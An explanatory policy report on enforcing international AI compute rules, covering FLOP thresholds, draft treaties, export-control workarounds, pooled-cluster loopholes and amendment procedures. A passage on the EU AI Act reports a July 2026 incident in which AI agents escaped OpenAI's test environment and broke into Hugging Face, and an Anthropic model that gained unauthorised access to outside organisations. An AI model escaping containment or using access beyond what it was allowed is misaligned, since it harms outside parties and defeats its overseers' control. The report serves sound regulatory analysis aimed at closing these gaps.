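# Enforcing international rules on AI compute when states resist

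## What international AI compute rules are and who can enforce them

International rules on AI compute limit or supervise the chips and computation that companies use to train and run AI models. The European Union supervises developers of very large models under its AI Act, and the United States and some of its allies restrict exports of advanced chips. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would cap the size of models worldwide, but no state has signed one, and as of December 2026 no binding global treaty on compute exists. Predictions of how such a treaty would fare against an unwilling government therefore have to draw on European law, export controls, the drafts, and older treaties on matters such as arms and the ozone layer.

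### Counting compute

*Compute* means the computation used to train or run an AI model, or the hardware that supplies it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. During training, a developer feeds a model text, images or other data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Engineers estimate training compute at about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

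*Inference*, or running the finished model, uses about two FLOP per parameter per token, so one answer takes very little compute compared with the training run. But the total grows with use, and it exceeds the training compute once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as were used to train it. Most rules count only training compute.

Training compute is a total, in FLOP. Hardware speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. The abbreviations look alike and people mix them up constantly, so it helps to have one conversion to hand. Nvidia's H100, the chip against which analysts measure most other AI chips, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for what the run really gets. So 100,000 H100s deliver

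100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

and they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Everything else scales from there. The same chips pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days and need about nine and a half months for 10²⁷. A tenth of the chips takes ten times as long. For newer or older hardware, analysts speak of *H100-equivalents*, meaning an amount of hardware with the computing speed of one H100.

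### Why regulators reach for compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most start from training compute. Compute stands in for danger, which nobody can measure before a model exists and which is hard to measure afterwards. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. A compute figure therefore works as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

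The alternatives in the same review are harder to administer. Training data quality has no standard measure, and model architecture and training algorithms are hard to quantify. The parameter count is easy to state, but it correlates with training compute and is harder to monitor. Many proposals use tests of a model's capabilities as a second step, but the results change with the wording of a prompt, and no tester can anticipate every dangerous use.

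Compute also has the advantage of being physical. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and others that calls it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable": inspectors can find it, suppliers can withhold it, and both can count it. The supply chain is narrow as well. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks:

- One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
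- TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

A rule on chips can start with five companies, while a rule on software would have to cover everyone with a computer. The power to enforce a chip rule therefore belongs to the very few governments where those companies, and chip designers such as Nvidia, have their headquarters and factories. Most states that might sign a compute treaty could not withhold any chips.

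Compute has drawbacks as a yardstick. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher whose critique the 2025 review discusses, points out that scaling laws are observed patterns that could stop holding. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold captures less and less of what its drafters intended. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who wrote the standard defence of compute thresholds, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months, but treaty bodies are not known for moving that quickly. Even so, when officials in one country must check compliance in another, compute seems better than a more refined measure that they couldn't count.

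### Supervision, export controls and caps

A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The best-known one is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, carries "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to train it. Although training compute triggers these duties, the Act is chiefly a *deployment rule*, a rule on releasing, selling or using a model, because it applies to companies that put models on the European market. President Biden's 2023 executive order similarly imposed a reporting duty from 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

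Under export controls, a government forbids companies in its jurisdiction to sell certain chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers without a licence. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is and where it is going. The controls set no training threshold, so they apply whatever the buyer plans to train.

The draft treaties go furthest, because they would forbid training above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four, all from 2025, give numerical thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a worldwide "pause button" for AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is the strictest of the four. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony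 Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both combine a licensing system with a ban above a higher threshold. The table gives the four proposals' thresholds, with the conversion from above applied in the last column.

| Draft | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Ban on processing speed above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring for training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring for processing speed above (FLOP per second) | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach the training ban |
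|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none | 2.9 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | none | 10²² | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶) | 7 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ (100 H100s) | 289 days |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ (1,000 H100s) | 289 days |

Miotti and Aguirre want licences in the middle range, while Scher and colleagues want monitoring. Two of the drafts also cover *post-training*, the training that developers do on a finished base model to make it follow instructions or reason better. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would require a new licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, with no FLOP threshold.

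The thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest would stop AI development below the level it has already reached, while the highest would let it go further. The first two drafts would have made it illegal to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the other two would have required Meta to get a licence. The AI Act allows Meta to train the model but makes the company answerable for its risks. A government that is content with European supervision could therefore find a treaty ban at the same threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP intolerable.

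The speed limits matter because they give inspectors years to find an illegal training run before it finishes, even if they miss its start. A data centre just below Miotti and colleagues' ban, with slightly under 10,000 H100s, would need almost eight years to reach the forbidden 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, just too small for Scher and colleagues' monitoring, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap on total training compute alone gives no such margin, as the three days in Al Ramiah and colleagues' row show.

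Earlier proposals mostly set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in drafts from 2023 and 2024. Miotti himself proposed the lowest, with Akash Wasil, but by 2025 the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* was ten thousand times higher. Some of the earlier drafts also had a middle tier for models that companies could not build but a single international laboratory could. Both reviews come from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for its own AI safety treaty, and their selection leans towards people who want strict limits. Few of the governments now discussing AI safety have endorsed thresholds close to these.

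### Who can bind whom

With few exceptions, international law binds a state only to rules it has agreed to. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has not accepted a treaty has no obligations under it. If fifty governments agreed to ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, a company in a fifty-first country could go on training, and its government would break no international law by allowing it. A widely followed practice can eventually become customary law that also binds states outside the treaty, but there is no record of such practice for compute limits. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

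Once a state has agreed to the rules, enforcement depends on the kind of body it has joined. A *multilateral body* is set up by states through a treaty and acts with their consent and cooperation. It can collect declarations, send inspectors where the treaty allows, and announce that a member has broken the rules. It has no police and usually no authority over companies. If a firm in a member state exceeds the cap, that state's government has to stop it under its own law. If the government is unwilling, the body can only persuade or penalise it, and some of the drafts contain penalty articles for that case. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a dangerous project, but the network could use only as much authority as member states allowed.

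A *supranational body*, such as the European Commission, makes decisions that bind its member states and their companies directly. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies in all 27 member states without separate national laws, and it binds even governments that voted against it. The Commission can demand documents from an AI developer and fine it without going through the developer's home government. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, further requests for information about recent safety incidents. The Commission's authority also rests on consent, which the member states gave when they joined the EU. A state cannot withdraw that consent for a single regulation and would have to leave the EU, as Britain did.

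No global supranational body exists, and no proposal now before governments would create one. That leaves two ways to put pressure on a *non-member*, a state outside the rule. Governments can set conditions on market access, as the EU does when it applies the AI Act to American models sold in Europe, or they can withhold supplies through export controls. Export controls bind only the exporting country's own companies, but they hurt states that never agreed to them, so they are the only compute rule that a single government can impose on an unwilling rival.

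### The state of play in December 2026

Governments have acted quickly since September, but mostly by issuing statements. On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to keep the most capable models under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

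Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed at the launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

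Three of those six, Britain, France and Japan, have since signed a similar declaration. They joined Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone on 9 November in a text that cites the Call among the efforts it builds on. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident reporting, the signatories agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The complaint is fair, because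 the text contains no penalties. The United States, China and India did not sign the declaration either.

Neither text mentions compute. The Call's thresholds are *capability* thresholds, which somebody would have to define and test for, and the Paris commitments concern evaluation, disclosure and incident reports. So for now, the diplomats and the treaty drafters are working on different things. The signatories also have few of the means to enforce a compute rule. Of the places where the five suppliers are based, only the Netherlands signed the Call at its launch. South Korea and the United States did not, nor did Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN.

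Canada has the most concrete proposal for an institution. In mid-September its prime minister, Mark Carney, said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. The G20 countries created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It issues recommendations and reviews how members carry them out, but it cannot compel anyone. The proposed Technology Stability Board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The minister, Evan Solomon, had raised it with G7 and G20 counterparts by 22 September. The Financial Stability Board needed no treaty, so a similar body for AI could start work soon. However, it would depend entirely on members' goodwill, and it would oversee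 the release of models but not their training.

The board has not started work yet. On 3 December, Solomon was still telling reporters in Ottawa that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, including CeSIA, ask EU leaders to back the board.

At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal by summit participants for shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. For many governments, the problem is too little compute, so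 it will be hard to win their support for a treaty that offers them only limits.

The EU has renewed its push for a global pact. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, writes that Brussels had failed to win over President Trump and now hopes for more progress after the November midterm elections, in which the Democrats took both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress, though she expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. But the EU would still need Trump's support for a treaty, because the president makes treaties, with the approval of two thirds of the senators present. A friendlier Congress could pass compute rules for American companies if the president signed them or enough members voted to override a veto.

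## Finding the loopholes in a compute rule

A *loophole* is conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its text. Inspectors can't stop it because there is no violation to find, so the only remedy is to reword the rule. But the line between using a loophole and cheating isn't always clear. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. It sorts the opportunities for avoision in the EU AI Act into three tiers: whether the Act covers a company's activities at all, whether an exemption applies, and which category the activities fall into. That order suits a company's lawyers, who start from what the company does, but someone drafting or repairing a rule starts from the text and will find it more useful to sort loopholes by the part of the sentence that fails.

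A typical compute rule boils down to something like "No party shall allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP in its jurisdiction." Four questions take it apart:

1. *What does the rule count?* It counts FLOP, and it adds them up per training run.
2. *Which activity does it cover?* It covers training, but not owning chips, running a finished model or selling access to one.
3. *Who must comply?* The parties must, and through them the companies and laboratories under their authority.
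4. *Where?* The rule applies in each party's jurisdiction, so it stops at the border of a non-member.

For each answer, the drafter writes down the closest lawful conduct that would be just as dangerous, then wording that would cover it, and then someone harmless whom the new wording would also cover. People tend to skip the last step, but it shows whether the new wording is worth adopting. Definitions and exemptions need the same check as the main clause. In the AI Act, most of the problems are in the definitions.

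### What the rule counts

If a cap applies to each training run and each stage of training counts as a separate run, a developer could train a model in several stages and keep each one below the cap. The AI Act deals with this by counting *cumulative* training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as work on a single model, including training after release and work that contractors do for the developer. If the developer merges existing models or builds on one, the compute that went into them counts too.

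The strictest of the treaty drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is looser on this point. It applies its bans to each run, and its definitions don't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. Inspectors must approve each run above 10²² FLOP, so they could refuse the later ones, but runs below that level need no approval. One extra sentence requiring all the training in a model's history to be added up would settle this.

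*Distillation* is harder to deal with. A developer trains a large "parent" model and then uses its output to train a smaller one, which gains much of the parent's ability with far less compute. The guidelines count the compute the parent uses to generate non-public training data, even data the developer discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent. A small model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, on data that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate, therefore has a total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is half the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and it stays the same whether the parent took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

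Leaving out the parent model's compute is defensible, because counting it would push every distilled model over the threshold, including ones small enough for a phone. The Act's threshold also only creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A treaty with only a FLOP cap has no such fallback, so its drafters would have to add a capability test for models distilled from a parent above the cap.

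The rules for counting compute also leave loopholes. Providers may report estimates that are off by up to 30% of the reported figure, so a model reported at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, could have taken almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. A stricter rule would apply the threshold to the top of the error range. Number formats also matter, because chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't shrink the total by switching formats.

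No training threshold covers compute spent at inference. Models that reason at length before answering get better results from the same training, and Scher and colleagues concede that this trend could undermine their plan. A limit on hardware covers inference too, since it applies whatever the chips are doing. The alternative is to account for all of a company's compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload, sort the workloads by whether they improve AI capabilities, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen worry most that a company could use compute held outside the company or label capabilities work as something else. It could do either without telling an explicit lie. Counting all compute closes the inference gap but leads to disputes over how to classify workloads.

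### How Nvidia's A800 and H800 met the American limits

The clearest case of a product built to fit a compute rule comes from export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell certain chips to China. The rule covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions, with a processing score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

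Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the link between chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the processing speed unchanged. The H800, a version of the newer H100 modified in the same way, followed in March 2023. Both were legal. Slow links hamper large training runs, where chips constantly exchange results, but good engineering can make up for much of the lost speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit they propose.

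The rule's weakness was that it required two conditions together. A manufacturer could avoid it by failing just one, and would naturally pick the one that mattered less to customers. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also added a test of *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if their density was at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A band of somewhat weaker chips required notice to the government.

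| Chip | Processing score | Link (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule | Licence for China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no | no |

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the second rule. The chip scored just below 2,400, where one part of the notice band began, and its density kept it out of the other part. Its processing was weak, but it had more memory than the H100 and faster access to it, which matter most when a chip runs a finished model. The rule did not measure memory. The US government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

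The processing score has held up better than the tests around it. It is now called Total Processing Performance, and Scher and colleagues use it in their draft treaty. An H100 does 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 990 × 16 = 15,840. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the score stays the same and the choice of format gives no advantage. The episode suggests that a rule should cover any chip that meets even one of its tests, and that it should place lighter duties on chips in a band below the limit, so that officials at least hear about those that land just under it. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, went further in December 2023 and warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would control it the very next day. A single government can do that, but a treaty body would need the power to add products to the list without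 renegotiating the treaty.

### Which activity triggers the duties

The AI Act attaches most of its duties for large models to *placing on the market*. The Chinese legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) traces the resulting gap to three definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. Article 2(8), quoted in an Apollo Research analysis of the Act, also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service.

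An incident in July 2026 showed that gap in practice. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents responsible were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and had escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. Although the incident harmed an outside company, the unreleased model was not on the market, so OpenAI was arguably not its provider and had no duties under the Act for that model.

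The Commission has acted as though the Act applies. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about this breach and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It is uncertain whether the office can require more. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the July breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

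Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Supervision therefore starts before training for a model headed for the market. A model also counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But the guidelines aren't binding on companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

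Internal use is a large category. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could keep a model in-house permanently. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers such use. Apollo Research argues that it does, because the exemption in Article 2(8) ends with any kind of deployment, internal or external. Even on that reading, testing before the first deployment stays exempt. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory with human participants. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, did not end the argument over internal use.

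American state laws have a different version of the problem. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the July breach arguably meets none of the four. They add that officials often can't tell whether an incident fits the definition until they have the information a report would give them.

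A better trigger would not be hard to write, because California's law already has wording that requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The duty for incidents could depend on what happened outside the company, whatever the model's status. Arnold and Llerena also propose that companies report periodically on their non-public models, which would remove the incentive to rush assessments just before a release.

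The EU has jurisdiction over companies that do all their training in California because its rules apply when a model is placed on the European market. It would lose that jurisdiction if the duty began with training instead. A drafter can keep the market trigger and widen the condition attached to it: *a provider may place a model on the market only if it applies the same safety and reporting duties to every model it has trained above 10²⁵ FLOP, released or not.* This would affect few harmless developers, because universities and small companies don't train at that scale. A treaty doesn't have the jurisdiction problem, since each party can regulate training on its own territory.

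### Who must comply, and where

Many companies build on models that somebody else has trained. Treating everyone who modifies a model as a provider would give a small firm that adapted a large model for dentists the same duties as OpenAI, but exempting them all would let a developer avoid the duties by starting from somebody else's model. The European Commission treats whoever modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold, which for models with systemic risk comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

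The limit is relative, so it grows with the original model's training compute. Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, slightly more than the rough estimate from its token count, which puts the one-third limit at about 1.27 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore add 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training to Llama without becoming a provider, while a new model with the same amount of training would exceed the 10²⁵ threshold and count as a systemic risk. The Commission reasons correctly that a given change takes more compute on a larger model, but that doesn't mean 10²⁵ FLOP of additional training is harmless. The guidelines also don't cover successive modifications by different companies. If three companies modify a model one after another, each adding 30% of the original compute, the result has had almost twice the original training without any of them becoming a provider.

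Adding an absolute ceiling to the fraction ("a third, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whichever is lower") would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would require a running total that is passed on with the model. That is harder, because people who modify freely downloadable models often don't know what earlier modifiers did. The Commission says that few modifications currently come near the limit and that it may change its approach. It could do so without new legislation, because the fraction appears only in the guidelines, not in the Act.

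Governments also tend to fall outside the rules. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If a system also has a civilian use, the Act does apply. The EU couldn't simply remove the exclusion by amending the Act, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

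A similar exclusion would defeat most of the purpose of a treaty that caps training, because military laboratories are what rival governments worry about. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has each party promise neither to conduct nor to permit oversized training runs, with no military exception. This means letting foreign inspectors into secret facilities. The draft gives inspectors only supervised access to data and forbids them to take data or storage devices out of the building, but these limits may not reassure a defence ministry.

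A foreign developer can stay outside the AI Act by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider and takes on duties for a model it did not train. A treaty that binds each party only "within its jurisdiction" leaves a wider gap, because a company could rent chips in a non-member's cloud or train through a foreign subsidiary. Drafters usually close this gap by extending the duty to people and companies under a party's control, wherever they operate.

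### Pooled clusters, a worked example

Suppose a draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of "any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents". A site with exactly 16 is free of monitoring. At 40% of maximum speed it delivers

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year of 31.5 million seconds. On its own it would take five years to reach the ban. Five such sites working on one model would take a single year. The training would break the ban, but each site would comply with the monitoring clause, and nobody would be watching.

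The cure is an *aggregation rule*, which tells the reader what to add together before comparing the total with the limit. A full version might read:

> Chips count as one cluster if they (a) are at the same site, (b) work on a common task over any network, or (c) belong to the same owner or to owners acting together.

Under (b), the five sites become a cluster of 80 H100-equivalents, five times the limit, as soon as they start working together. Under (c), they become a cluster as soon as one owner acquires them all, even if they are never connected.

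The draft by Scher and colleagues already includes (a) and (b), but not (c). It also counts machines together if their connections total more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet access. Because the draft forbids secret pooling, the classification used here treats it as a violation rather than a loophole. The violation is hard to prove because the owner of a small site can always deny that it belongs to anything larger.

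Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), returned to the problem in April 2026 with *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. The paper adds a memory limit to the definition, so that a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. For example, 107 H20s stay just below 16 H100-equivalents by processing score alone, but the memory limit allows only 13 because each has 96 gigabytes. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

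An *anti-circumvention clause*, by contrast, bans actions according to their purpose. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids governments to break up, conceal or reassign chips to escape registration, or to rotate small stockpiles among sites to defeat monitoring. Such a clause covers tricks that the drafters did not foresee, but somebody has to prove intent, which is difficult against a company and harder against a government. American banking law combines such a clause with an aggregation rule. Banks must add up each customer's cash transactions for the day and report totals above $10,000, and splitting a payment to avoid the report is itself a crime. Adding up the transactions catches most cases without any inquiry into motives. A compute rule needs the same combination and should rely mainly on aggregation.

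All of this burdens small users. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, three servers with eight H100s each in one university building are a covered cluster. The university would have to place them in a declared facility open to inspectors, and the government would have to update its register every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until somebody certified its destruction. Adding (c) would extend these requirements to a university with one server on each of three campuses.

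Hobbyists could fare worse. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a processing score of about 5,285, so 48 of them exceed 16 H100-equivalents. If 48 volunteers with these cards lent their home computers to a shared research project, (b) would make the computers a covered cluster. The volunteers couldn't practically move them to a declared facility, so the project would have to stop.

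The burden shrinks if the duties depend on which part of the rule applies. Common ownership could trigger only a yearly declaration of how many chips the owner has and where they are, with full monitoring reserved for chips that share a site or a task. The drafters could also ignore sites with fewer than, say, eight H100-equivalents when adding up an owner's chips. That would exempt the three campuses if their servers were slightly smaller, but an owner could still keep 80 H100s undeclared by spreading them over a little more than ten sites instead of five.

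## Changing the rule when some member states object

New wording closes a loophole only once member states adopt it, and a government that profits from the loophole will try to stop them. Its chances of blocking the change depend on the amendment procedure, which the founding members usually wrote years earlier without knowing who would need it. The procedures below are ordered by how much power they give an objecting state, from most to least.

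### Consensus, and how the EU got around a Russian veto

Under a consensus rule, any member can block a change. The Wassenaar Arrangement works this way. Its 42 members coordinate export controls on conventional arms and *dual-use* goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as advanced chips. The members agree on a common list, which each government then puts into its own law. They include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China or Taiwan.

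Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The other members can't expel Russia because that would also require a unanimous vote, including Russia's, according to an analysis in the trade journal WorldECR (2024). Members can still agree on uncontroversial changes. In 2025 they revised the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and dropped some temperature sensors, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

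France, Germany, the Netherlands and several other EU states responded with national lists, which could differ in wording and coverage. The European Commission then put blocked items on the common EU list, which EU law lets it update to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of groups like Wassenaar. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments on additional items. The Commission treated this as enough, even though Wassenaar itself had not listed the items. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added them to the EU list and took effect on 15 November, after Parliament and the Council raised no objections within two months.

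The detour took just under six months. A second update has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers more integrated circuits and extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs software company AEB.

Changing the rule without the objecting state works for export controls because a supplier can withhold chips whether or not Russia agrees. It wouldn't work for a cap on training. The willing states could lower the cap for themselves, but the state that vetoed the change, which is probably the one the others were worried about, could keep training above it.

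### Amendments that bind only the states that ratify

Under the Vienna Convention's default rule for treaties with many parties, no state can veto an amendment, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it, and the others stay under the old text. States usually accept an amendment by ratifying it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needs an amendment to cover a new group of chemicals. In October 2016 its parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. It took effect in January 2019 for the first countries to ratify it. China and India joined the amendment in 2021, and the United States joined in October 2022, six years after its adoption.

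If an amendment to a compute treaty tightened the training cap but bound only the states that ratified it, the first to ratify would accept a stricter limit than the holdouts. Drafters can prevent this by providing that an amendment takes effect only once certain named states have ratified it, but this gives each of those states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it still isn't in force because several of them have never ratified it.

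### Majority adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for chemicals it already covers. The parties can *adjust* the reduction schedules, and an adjustment binds every party, including those that opposed it, six months after formal notice. A government that won't accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty.

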